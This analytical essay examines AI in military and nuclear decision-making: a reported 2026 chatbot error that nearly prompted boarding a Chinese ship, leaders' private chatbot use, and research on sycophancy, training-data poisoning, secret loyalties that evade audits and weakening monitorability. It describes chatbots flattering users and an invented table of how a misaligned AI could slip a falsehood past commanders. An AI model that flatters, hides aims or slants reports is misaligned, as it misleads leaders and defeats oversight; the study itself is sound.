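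Payne's games give this hope mixed support. The models described their opponents well, and Claude's forecasts in particular were usually close. But GPT-5.2 attributed Claude's habit of going further than it had signalled to poor judgement, while Payne thinks it was deliberate. Gemini warned that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide a real strike, but still forecast that GPT-5.2 would show restraint. An AI may therefore explain an enemy's motives convincingly and still be wrong about what the enemy will do next.

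James Johnson of the University of Aberdeen gives the strongest warning in *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink* (2026). He uses "synthetic foresight" to mean AI-generated visions of the future that people begin to treat as predictions, and he expects three kinds of harm from it. Planners who read many vivid scenarios of nuclear war may come to see an unlikely event as normal. An AI may present an ambiguous move, such as a military exercise, as clear proof of hostile intent. And each side may react to its own forecasts in ways that seem to confirm the other side's.

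Johnson illustrates the last danger with an invented crisis over Taiwan in 2028. An American system estimates an 82 per cent chance of a Chinese missile strike. An officer suggests that China may only be holding a drill, but the admiral in charge raises the alert. A Chinese system classifies the alert as preparation for an attack. China mobilises its missile brigades, and the American system's estimate rises to 95 per cent.

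The second American estimate gives too much weight to China's mobilisation. Raising the chance of an attack from 82 to 95 per cent raises the odds from about 4.6:1 to 19:1, so the system treated the mobilisation as about four times as probable if China had been planning to attack as if it had not. But China would probably have mobilised in response to the American alert in either case, so this likelihood ratio should have been close to 1 and the estimate should hardly have changed. The KGB's officers in London made a similar mistake when they reported signs that their own instructions had sent them to find.

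Johnson wrote the crisis as fiction, with help from ChatGPT and other models, so it can illustrate the danger but not measure it. He accepts that well-run institutions might use the same tools to encourage restraint, and calls for war games to test his ideas. To start with the first kind of harm, researchers could give one group of planners twenty AI-written scenarios that end in nuclear war and another group twenty that end in a settlement, then ask both groups how likely war is in a new crisis.

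AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* raises a more basic objection, that no political leader would consult an AI about the most important decision of his life. That may be true of the final decision, but staff officers could use simulations for years beforehand to write the war plans a president would have to choose from.

Keay and Johnson mostly discuss different uses of simulations. Keay wants planners to explore many possible wars in peacetime, when they have time to argue about them, whereas Johnson's worst case is a percentage on a screen during a crisis. A simulation can help if it produces an option that nobody in the room had thought of, like McNamara's blockade on the first day of the Cuban crisis, because advisers can then judge the option on its merits. The share of simulated wars that end in nuclear use is much less helpful, since it can change with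 the model, the goal, the deadline or 50 words of instructions. Running the same model a thousand times would make that percentage look more precise but no more accurate. Planners who use these tools would do better to include the options in the briefing without the percentages.

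## The false AI report about a Chinese ship in 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, American forces received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Troops prepared to board the ship, and aircraft took off. Officials stopped the operation after discovering that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The commanders in this case were real, unlike the leaders AI models had played or advised in the simulations.

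CNN made the episode public on 18 September 2026, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). There is no sign that anyone considered using nuclear weapons. The false report was an error, and there is no sign that anyone tampered with the chatbot or that it was pursuing an aim of its own. But a deliberate falsehood could reach commanders in the same way.

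### From a cargo list to a boarding party

The analyst who wrote the report worked for US Special Operations Command, which oversees the American military's commando forces. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), a detailed summary of CNN's reporting, the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii had supplied intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The analyst entered this intelligence into a chatbot and asked about it.

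The wording of the question could have affected the answer. "Could this be for a nuclear weapons programme?" is more likely to get a yes than "What is this material?", because many ordinary pumps, metals and electronic parts could be used in such a programme. KGB headquarters had created a similar problem by asking its stations only for signs of an attack.

The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) from government databases. It misidentified the ship's cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the analyst did not notice.

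It is unclear what kind of mistake the chatbot made. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the conclusion as made up, while CNN wrote only that the chatbot "inaccurately identified the material". The chatbot may have invented the parts, or it may have misjudged the purpose of real goods with both civilian and nuclear uses, as the CIA did with Iraq's aluminium tubes. Anyone who compared the report with the manifest could have caught an invention, but catching a mistake about real goods might have required a specialist.

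The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. In *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), a shipping journalist observes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like conventional intelligence. Shanahan had warned about this kind of unlabelled AI text.

A label would have given commanders a reason to ask how the finding arose. Suppose that one cargo ship in a thousand carried parts for nuclear weapons, and that a chatbot flagged 90 per cent of those ships and 1 per cent of the others. For every 1,000 ships it checked, it would flag about one that carried parts and ten that did not, so a flagged ship would have only about an 8 per cent chance of carrying them. If other evidence had already raised that chance to one in twenty before the chatbot checked the ship,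 a flag would raise it to about 83 per cent. A commander who saw only the finished report could not tell which case applied.

Commanders treated the report as accurate and planned to intercept the ship. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces long passages of CNN's coverage, in which four sources described the plans. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two and another source said that military planes were in the air. Just before the operation, officials "dug deeper" into the report and found that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. It is unclear what prompted them to check.

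### How solid is the story?

Other news outlets soon changed the details. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with discovering that the report came from AI, but according to CNN, the analyst wrote the report and other officials found the problem. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) blames the analyst for misidentifying the cargo, while CNN blames the chatbot. These articles all rely on CNN, so they do not independently confirm its account, and counting them as separate evidence would repeat a mistake that analysts made about Iraq.

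CNN's four sources were all anonymous, and only one called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. That distinction may matter less than it seems, because a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones. The chatbot apparently had access to classified databases, which could have made its answer seem better informed.

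The claim about war is especially hard to judge. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, goes further and writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. For that to happen, American troops would have had to board the ship, China to respond with force, and both governments to let the fighting grow into a nuclear war. This was possible, but it would have taken many more bad decisions. The Maritime Executive's expectation of a serious diplomatic incident is more realistic, though even that would have been dangerous between two nuclear powers in the middle of another war.

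### The Pentagon's strategy and the response

In January 2026, a few months before the near miss, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released an Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy intended to make the armed forces "AI-first". According to Schuler, it covers AI for battle management and decision support, from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution" (finding and striking a target). It also aims to turn intelligence into military capabilities faster. A memo announcing the strategy said the department's three million soldiers and civilian staff would get access to leading AI models, including for classified work, according to a CNN report quoted by The Jerusalem Post.

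Officials told CNN that the United States could not risk falling behind an adversary such as China. That is a serious argument, since slow analysis can also get people killed in a war. But giving AI to so many people creates many more chances for error. If one in a thousand of the three million people put a chatbot's finding into a report each week, and one in a hundred of those reports contained a serious mistake, about 30 such mistakes would circulate every week.

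The Pentagon already had principles that required its AI to be traceable, reliable and governable, and its staff to use appropriate judgement. The false report evidently fell short on traceability, because officials had to investigate before they learned that AI had helped to write it. CNN also reported that different parts of the military and intelligence agencies used different systems and safety procedures, and had no single standard for checking AI output. There is no public evidence that the strategy caused this mistake, but Hegseth had promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers", and useful checks such as a second analyst's review can be mistaken for such barriers.

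Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN's requests for comment. Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, wrote to Hegseth and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to ask that inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, investigate with unrestricted access. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) quotes the letter at length. The senators cautiously called the case a "potential AI-hallucination" and asked whether the government had kept other serious targeting failures secret. They also criticised the administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, an AI directive from the previous administration, and for treating safeguards as obstacles.

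The senators also wanted an investigation of an American strike in Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting system had reportedly relied on outdated maps. AI's part in that strike is less clear. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that investigators attributed the bombing of an Iranian school, which killed an estimated 120 children, to an analyst's note that others missed and to systems that did not share information. Better software might have prevented such a failure. In October, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, a separate sign of weak oversight.

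China's state-run Global Times published Chinese analysts' reactions in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026). One of them, Shen Yi of Fudan University, warned that it is dangerous to put speed ahead of verification. Xi Jinping was due to visit Washington on 24 September, six days after CNN published its story, and experts were already urging both governments to discuss the risks of AI.

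### Would leaders listen to an AI?

In June 2026, three months before the story broke, AI Frontiers published a commentary arguing that no political leader would let an AI decide on nuclear war or "blindly follow its advice". It argues that leaders who reach the top trust their own judgement, and that a politician who proposed giving a machine this power would lose office. Only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". Authoritarian leaders, according to the commentary, are even less willing to share control. It also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the Chinese military published for potential suppliers, which found that none of the requests concerned nuclear decisions.

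Armed forces also have less use for AI in a nuclear strike than in a conventional war. In the first four weeks of the war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets, about 360 a day, and many of them moved. Most nuclear targets are large, and planners usually choose them in advance.

These are good reasons to doubt that a president will ask a chatbot whether to launch. But the commentary assumes that AI could decide a nuclear strike only if a leader asked its advice or had already handed over the decision. The ship incident showed another way AI can influence military action. An analyst consulted a chatbot, and commanders received its conclusion as ordinary intelligence. Even a commander who despised chatbots would have had no reason to reject the report, because nothing about its appearance showed that AI had written it.

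The commentary partly anticipated the ship incident. It warned that AI could cause leaders to misjudge their enemies, and that language models trained largely on the open internet were poorly suited to war. It also noted that leaders under time pressure tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. The incident supports these warnings. However, the commentary also said that nothing about AI's use in the war with Iran bore out the fears of researchers who study AI and nuclear weapons. The near miss with China would have been a reason to reconsider that claim, even though the planned operation was conventional.

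The incident is only a partial test of whether AI could influence a nuclear decision. CNN described an operation by military commanders, and a president would presumably demand much stronger evidence before using a nuclear weapon than the commanders needed to board a ship. A warning of incoming missiles would normally come from satellites and radar, which can be checked against each other. But no sensor can measure whether an enemy intends to attack, so a president depends on written intelligence to judge that, and AI can influence this intelligence even if no one consults it about the decision.

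### How a deliberate falsehood could take the same path

Someone who wanted to mislead American commanders would need to change surprisingly little about what happened in 2026:

| Step | What happened | How someone could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The chatbot combined public and classified material | An enemy plants a false shipping record or alters a database |
| Answering the question | The chatbot misidentified the cargo by mistake | A compromised or misaligned AI gives a false answer on purpose |
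| Writing the report | AI put the finding into the standard format | The format hides where the claim came from |
| Preparing to act | Commanders trusted the report | They trust a false report in the same way |
| Checking again | Officials found the mistake | Planted evidence makes the claim appear correct |

A deliberate falsehood would differ most from an error at the last step. A mistake leaves the original evidence intact, so someone who goes back to the manifest has a good chance of finding the mistake. But if an enemy had planted matching entries in a port's records and a company's website, a second look could make officials more confident in the false report. For example, a country that wanted the United States and China to quarrel might describe a harmless cargo in terms that an AI would associate with nuclear weapons, and it would not need access to the American system to do so.

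A misaligned AI could also choose a claim that was difficult to check in the time available, or cite real intercepts that seemed to support its claim. If the same AI wrote the final report, it could leave out anything that might make a reader suspicious. These are hypothetical cases, whereas the 2026 chatbot made a mistake that officials could find.

In August 2026, shortly before CNN published its story, the head of Special Operations Command, Admiral Frank Bradley, told a conference in Honolulu that the government was working to protect its data from attacks by AI agents, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*. Such protection would make tampering harder, but it would probably not have prevented the false report from his own command, since the chatbot apparently reached the wrong answer without anyone altering the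 data.

### Did the human checks work?

The Maritime Executive concludes that the mistake was "merely a misuse of resources" because officials caught it in time. This view has some merit, since the officials questioned a report that their colleagues had accepted and stopped an operation when aircraft were already flying. A fully automated system might have gone ahead with it. No one boarded the ship, which continued its voyage.

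But the first human check had failed. The analyst passed on the chatbot's answer, and commanders acted on it. Biddle points out that the AI nearly misled the United States even under direct human supervision. The officials who caught the error had a reason to doubt the answer and time to investigate it, which the analyst apparently lacked. A president with ten minutes to respond to a supposed missile attack might have neither.

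One success is also weak evidence of how often such checks work, because a check that catches 90 per cent of errors is only twice as likely to catch a given error as one that catches 45 per cent. CNN's sources said that comparable mistakes had happened before. To judge the checks, investigators would need to know how many false reports reached commanders, how many of those were caught, and whether officials examined this one because a standing rule required it or because someone happened to have doubts.

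Missing an error would also do much more harm in a nuclear crisis. If American troops had boarded the ship, they could have opened the cargo, found the mistake and apologised, although someone might already have died. A leader who ordered a pre-emptive nuclear strike could not undo it after learning that the enemy had never planned to attack.

The senators wanted standards strict enough that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No agency could guarantee this, and human analysts make serious errors too. A more practical rule would cover any claim that might trigger an operation. Before forces begin to move, someone who had not used the chatbot would have to trace the claim back to the original evidence. In the case of the Chinese ship, that would have meant reading the manifest before the aircraft took off.

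## Leaders' private use of chatbots

A second reader can check a chatbot's claim only if someone puts it in a report. When a leader questions a chatbot in private, colleagues may never see the question or the answer. Several politicians and officers have said they use chatbots, though none of the public accounts concerns nuclear weapons.

### Who asks, and about what

In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he used AI tools such as ChatGPT "quite often" for a second opinion. *AI in government?* (Danh, 2025) reports that he asked questions such as what others had done and "should we think the complete opposite?" His press secretary called the chatbot a "sounding board" and said that no security-sensitive information went into it, according to Euronews (2025). This addresses the worry about leaks, but a chatbot used this way can still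 change a prime minister's mind.

Peter Kyle, a former British technology secretary, asked ChatGPT for policy advice and for podcasts to appear on. Tech.eu (2026) reports that his successor, Liz Kendall, uses AI only outside work. Staff may use a chatbot even if the leader doesn't. In November 2026 a photograph showed an aide to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking ChatGPT to make a speech "a little more emotive". Downing Street replied that Burnham writes most of his own speeches (Lloyd, 2026, *No 10 says PM writes ‘most of his own speeches’*).

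Leaders' private use of chatbots is hard to separate from their official use. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has said he uses chatbots for one to two hours a day to structure his thinking. But his ministry told the campaign group AlgorithmWatch that he did not use them at all "in his capacity as Digital Minister", according to the group's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* The two statements are consistent only if using a chatbot to structure his thinking counts as private use.

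Major General William Taylor, acting commander of the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters in October 2025 that "Chat and I are really close lately". According to DefenseScoop's *Eighth Army commander eyes generative AI to inform how he leads*, he was trying to build models to help with decisions that affect his organisation and its readiness. He did not name a product. Futurism's *Fire When Ready* added "GPT" to his words in square brackets and reported that he used ChatGPT for military decisions. His office later clarified the remarks, and The Blaze quotes a statement that he was helping the army explore how AI can strengthen decision-making.

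Donald Trump's case matters most, because he alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons. In November 2025 his press secretary said of his AI use, "I've never witnessed it" (Business Insider's *Politicians are slowly but surely starting to try out AI for themselves*). *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard 2026) quotes a TIME article reporting that Elon Musk came to the Oval Office the next month for a secret meeting, where Trump spent hours questioning Musk's chatbot, Grok, about his own presidency and legacy. Trump also asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. An official who was present told TIME that Grok called Maduro a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator and predicted that many Venezuelans would celebrate. American forces seized Maduro in January, crowds celebrated, and officials said that Trump was impressed by Grok.

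*Donald Trump Refuses to Say What He Uses AI for* (Abravanel, 2026) reports that Trump confirmed in September 2026 that he uses AI but refused to say what for. There is no evidence that Grok's answer decided the operation, according to The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026), and Trump was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats when he asked Grok. Raw Story's *'Hard to convince him to do anything'* (2026) adds that advisers are alarmed by the weight he gives Grok, but it relies on the same TIME reporting. Grok's prediction was also fairly easy to make, so it is a poor reason to trust the chatbot on whether a nuclear rival is about to attack.

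### How training on approval produces agreement

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. It comes largely from training, in which people rate the chatbot's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones that scored well. Raters often can't check whether an answer is accurate, and many of them like to hear that they are right, so the training rewards agreement as well as accuracy.

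Batista and Griffiths (2026) suggest in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that a model may also treat a request for help as a request for confirmation. They cite tests by Wang and colleagues in which models from seven families agreed, on average, 64 per cent of the time when a user simply stated a wrong belief.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT "dangerously" sycophantic, in the words of a BBC headline, but this did not solve the problem. Batista and Griffiths tested a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1, on 557 people who had to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three were even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". After each guess the chatbot supplied another sequence, and people rated how likely their guess was to be right.

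| How the chatbot chose its examples | People who found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.1 with no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

GPT-5.1's normal behaviour had much the same effect as instructing it to confirm people's guesses. Random examples helped most, because they included sequences people would not have thought to ask for.

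Developers have since replaced the models in these experiments, and newer ones could be either more agreeable or less. A government would need to test the version its officials use.

### What flattery does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of a set of harmful actions, which included forging a signature. On posts from a Reddit forum, chosen because readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. Because the posts were selected this way, even a fair judge would have sided with some of the writers, so the 51 per cent figure overstates the models' bias.

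The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. Some received a reply endorsing their behaviour in a personal conflict, and others received one criticising it. The figures below compare the first group with the second.

| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, adviser described as AI or human | +43% | −21% |
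| Real conflict from the person's past, live chat | +25% | −10% |

When people wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received endorsement. There was no neutral group, so some of the gap may exist because criticism helped rather than because flattery did harm. A quarrel with a friend is very different from a nuclear crisis, but both sides in a crisis need to see how their own behaviour looks to the other. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

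People trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to return to it. Those who believed the advice came from an AI rated it lower than those who believed it came from a person, but it influenced both groups equally. A president with a low opinion of chatbots may therefore be less protected from their influence than he supposes.

Political opinions respond in a similar way. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, had 3,285 people talk to chatbots about subjects such as gun control and immigration. Agreeable chatbots made people more extreme in their views and more certain of them. The third experiment, which Hedrih (2026) explains in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, separated facts from praise. One-sided facts caused most of the added certainty, while praise mainly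 made the conversation more enjoyable, so a leader unmoved by compliments could still be misled by a selective list of facts.

### Four evenings with a chatbot

Suppose a leader puts the chance of an imminent attack at 30 per cent, but no attack is coming. Ten accurate reports about the enemy arrive each day. A report has a 60 per cent chance of being alarming if an attack is coming and a 40 per cent chance if not. An alarming report picked at random therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5.

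Suppose a leader asks a chatbot a leading question every evening, such as "What are they doing to prepare?" The chatbot answers with one alarming report from that day. The leader assumes the report is typical and multiplies their estimated odds of an attack by 1.5.

| Evening | Accurate report that the chatbot supplies | Leader's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first | None | 30% |
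| 1 | A missile brigade has left its base | 39% |
| 2 | The enemy's president has cancelled a trip | 49% |
| 3 | A naval port has closed to civilian ships | 59% |
| 4 | Military hospitals have called in extra staff | 68% |

On the fourth evening the leader passes 60 per cent, the simple model's threshold for striking first, without having read any false statements.

The leader's mistake was to treat a selected report as a random one, as Moscow did with the KGB's report on blood donors. Even when no attack is coming, at least one of the ten reports will be alarming on 99.4 per cent of days (1 − 0.6¹⁰), so the true likelihood ratio was close to 1. On a typical such day, four reports would be alarming and six reassuring. If the leader had read all ten of these on the first evening, the estimate would have fallen to about 16 per cent.

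In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated 100-round conversations between a sycophantic chatbot and a user who reasoned perfectly from the evidence. Restricting the chatbot to true statements made users less likely to become certain of something false, but did not prevent it. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also reduced the problem without eliminating it. Among warned users, a chatbot that selected true facts misled them more than one that made things up, probably because selection is harder to detect. The simulated users had no other source of information, so how often this would happen to real people is unknown.

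However, an abstract reproduced by Human Progress describes an experiment in which AI advice, on average, moved people away from their first leanings. The 1,500 participants took advice on 30 kinds of decision in economics and the social sciences, and the AI flattered them and favoured considerations that supported those leanings. Perhaps they had already thought of the arguments for their own side, so they learned more from the few opposing points. A mildly sycophantic chatbot might therefore do little harm, or even some good, to a user who asks open questions, but the leader in the example heard no opposing points.

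### Courtiers and yes-men

Chandra and colleagues compare sycophantic chatbots to those who flattered King Lear into madness. But human flatterers usually want something, and a leader who knows what it is can discount their advice. A chatbot's flattery may be harder to discount, because people in experiments by Rathje and colleagues saw agreeable chatbots as unbiased. Human flatterers also have some reason to speak up before a nuclear war, because they could die in it.

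A leader can consult a chatbot after the advisers have gone home and ask it the same question as often as they like. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's advisers had to argue in front of one another, so someone could object to a weak claim within minutes. In a private chat, only the leader sees the chatbot's claims. The leader may then arrive at the next meeting with a firm opinion and no obvious source for it, and advisers would be arguing against claims they had never seen.

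The company that runs the chatbot may keep a log, so a chat can leave a fuller record than a private spoken conversation. In October 2026 two senior Democrats in Congress, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, told the White House that the law requires it to preserve official exchanges with chatbots as presidential records. The White House replied that it keeps every document it must, according to InternetUA's *Трамп може радитись з ШІ щодо важливих політичних рішень* (2026). Preserved records would help later investigators, but colleagues can't challenge a conversation during a crisis if they don't know it took place.

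The two Democrats also worried that outsiders, including a chatbot's developers, could manipulate its answers. Ordinary sycophancy requires no such tampering and no hidden aim, because the chatbot simply agrees with the views the leader expresses.

### Asking a chatbot to disagree

Kristersson's question about thinking the complete opposite is a sensible defence, and some evidence supports it. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, disagreeable chatbots made people less certain and less extreme. In the number puzzle, examples that contradicted people's guesses lowered their confidence by about 21 points, and more people found the rule than when GPT-5.1 behaved normally.

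But a chatbot that disagrees helps only if people want the disagreement. Participants preferred the agreeable chatbots and saw the disagreeable ones as highly biased. A frightened leader could easily dismiss the opposing case because the chatbot had been instructed to make it.

A chatbot that always argues against its user is also no more informative than one that always agrees. If it supplied one reassuring report each evening, the leader in the example would lower their estimate of the chance of an attack from 30 per cent to about 8 per cent in four evenings, even if an attack were coming. Random examples worked best in the number puzzle, which suggests asking for all ten of the day's reports, or a random few, instead of a case for either side.

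An aide could also ask the chatbot "Why are they about to attack?" in one conversation and "Why are they only bluffing?" in another. If it agrees with both premises, the leader should ignore its agreement and read the reports.

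## AI systems with hidden aims and the slow slanting of estimates

A chatbot with a hidden aim would push all its users in the same direction, whatever they already thought, whereas a sycophantic one follows each user's opinions. If it helped to write threat estimates, a chatbot with a hidden aim could make a rival state look slightly more dangerous every month without including a claim that anyone could prove false. There is no public evidence that this has happened to a government, but researchers have built AI models with hidden aims and tested whether auditors could find those aims.

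### Who could slant an AI

Developers can most easily give a model a hidden aim, because they choose what it learns from and can adjust it before any customer sees it. The company's managers might decide to do this, or a government with power over them, or one employee with enough access. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) use the term "secret loyalty" for a model that covertly advances someone's interests while appearing to work normally. They think the temptation is growing because governments increasingly use AI for national security and policy.

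An outsider could instead tamper with the text a model learns from. Developers collect far more text than people can check, much of it from the public web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) identifies one way to do this, which is to add material to other people's web pages. Researchers have also planted hidden behaviour in the memory or stored documents that an AI assistant consults, according to *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), but tampering this late requires access to the system.

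A misaligned AI would acquire its aim by accident during training. For example, a model that received good ratings for alarming summaries might come to treat alarming its readers as a goal in itself.

A government could threaten to retaliate against a foreign intruder, but threats can't deter an accident. It might also struggle to tell whether an intruder or an accident had caused an AI's slant. An American president who learned that an AI had exaggerated the Chinese threat for two years might suspect the developer, a third country or nobody, and a wrong accusation during a crisis would add to the danger.

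### What auditors found and missed

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes from scratch and found that 250 planted documents were enough to give every model a hidden reaction to a secret phrase, although 100 were not. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, and the planted documents made up 0.00016 per cent of its training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of a model's training data, which would have made large models very hard to poison.

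The hidden reactions were crude: the models produced gibberish after the secret phrase, and in a related experiment a model switched from English to German. A consistent slant in judgements about an enemy would be much subtler, and nobody knows how many documents it would take to plant one. The planted behaviour must also survive whatever the developer does to the model next. The language switch slowly weakened when Souly and colleagues continued training the model on clean text, but *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* cites studies in which planted behaviour survived the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

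Lamerton and Roger trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5, a freely available model, to favour one politician by encouraging extreme acts, but only with users who already held certain views. The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of the conversations that met the conditions and in at most 2.5 per cent of similar ones that did not. Auditors who could question the models but not inspect them found nothing, even when they knew that a secret loyalty existed and what triggered it. Auditors who knew whom the model favoured, but not what triggered the loyalty, succeeded between zero and 17 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the questioning technique.

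Inspecting the training data worked much better. Another AI read samples of the data and picked out planted examples even when they made up only about 3 per cent of it, though less precisely than when they were common. A government that buys a finished model usually can't see this data, so it would have to rely on the developer to inspect it, which doesn't help if the developer planted the loyalty.

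Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested a wider range of hidden behaviours. They trained 56 versions of another freely available model, Llama 3.3, to have one of 14 behaviours each, and then trained each version not to disclose it. One of the behaviours was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI auditor investigated each version 16 times and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour at the end of each attempt. At least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of attempts when the auditor could only chat with the model. The best extra tool, which used a second AI to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58 per cent. On the versions that were hardest to audit, the success rate averaged 22 per cent across all the tools.

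These averages cover all 14 behaviours, some of which, such as constant flattery, were easy to notice in ordinary answers. The auditor also knew that every model had a hidden behaviour. A real auditor would have to decide whether an odd answer about Russia came from a planted preference or was a defensible opinion. The test did not measure how often auditors would wrongly flag a model that had no hidden behaviour.

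Future audits may well get better results. The auditor ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and developers have since released much stronger ones. In an earlier exercise that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, three of four human teams found a model's hidden aim. But researchers had planted the aims in all these experiments, so the results can't show how often hidden aims would arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that an aim that emerged gradually might be harder to find than one added in a short burst of extra training.

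### Why oversight is getting harder

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable AI models before their release, published *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* in May 2026. The report, based partly on 25 interviews with experts, divides oversight into auditing models before use, monitoring them during use and investigating incidents afterwards. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

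One of these properties is visible reasoning, the text many models write while working out an answer. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without it, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute doesn't think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet. It also says that developers cannot guarantee their systems will behave as intended, and that one system misbehaved during the institute's own testing.

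Losing visible reasoning would make slanted threat estimates much harder to detect. Monitors usually look for forbidden actions, such as copying a secret file. An AI that writes a slightly alarming summary has done nothing forbidden, because writing summaries is its job. A monitor that could read the AI's reasoning might see that it left out a reassuring report on purpose. Without the reasoning, the monitor would have to read all the original reports and judge whether the summary's emphasis was fair, which experienced analysts often disagree about.

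Detection also depends heavily on developers. According to RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, most warnings would come from developers' own tests and monitoring, with few independent checks. And a model may behave differently in tests than in use.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the International AI Safety Report's judgement that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do that, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Slanting an estimate would take less capability, because officials would already have given the AI the documents and asked it for the estimate.

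### Two years of slightly slanted reports

An invented example shows how a small slant could add up. Suppose a leader puts the chance of an imminent attack by a rival at 5 per cent. Each month an AI writes a report on the rival that makes harmless events look slightly threatening. The leader gives each report a likelihood ratio of 1.1 as evidence of a coming attack. An honest report with that ratio would appear, for example, in 55 per cent of months if an attack was coming and in 50 per cent if not, so each report raises the leader's estimate only slightly.

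To update a belief, multiply its odds by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence. A chance of 5 per cent means odds of 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.053. After 24 reports,

odds = 0.053 × 1.1²⁴ ≈ 0.053 × 9.85 ≈ 0.52,

which is a chance of 0.52 ÷ 1.52, or 34 per cent.

Then a crisis begins, and satellites detect the rival's missile brigades leaving their bases. This genuine signal is three times as likely if an attack is coming as if one is not. It raises the odds of an attack to about 1.56, or a probability of 61 per cent, just above the 60 per cent threshold at which striking first looks better than waiting.

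| Ratio of each monthly report | Belief after 24 reports | Belief after the crisis signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no slant) | 5% | 14% |
| 1.05 (checks remove about half the slant) | 15% | 34% |
| 1.1 (full slant) | 34% | 61% |

The last two rows suggest that imperfect checks can still be worth having, since removing about half of the slant leaves the leader far below the threshold. The result is also sensitive to the number of reports. After 23 reports instead of 24, the final figure would have been 59 per cent.

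The example assumes that the leader takes every report at face value and counts each one as new evidence, although all 24 have the same slant. It also assumes that the reports do not change how the leader interprets the crisis signal, but a frightened leader would probably read too much into it.

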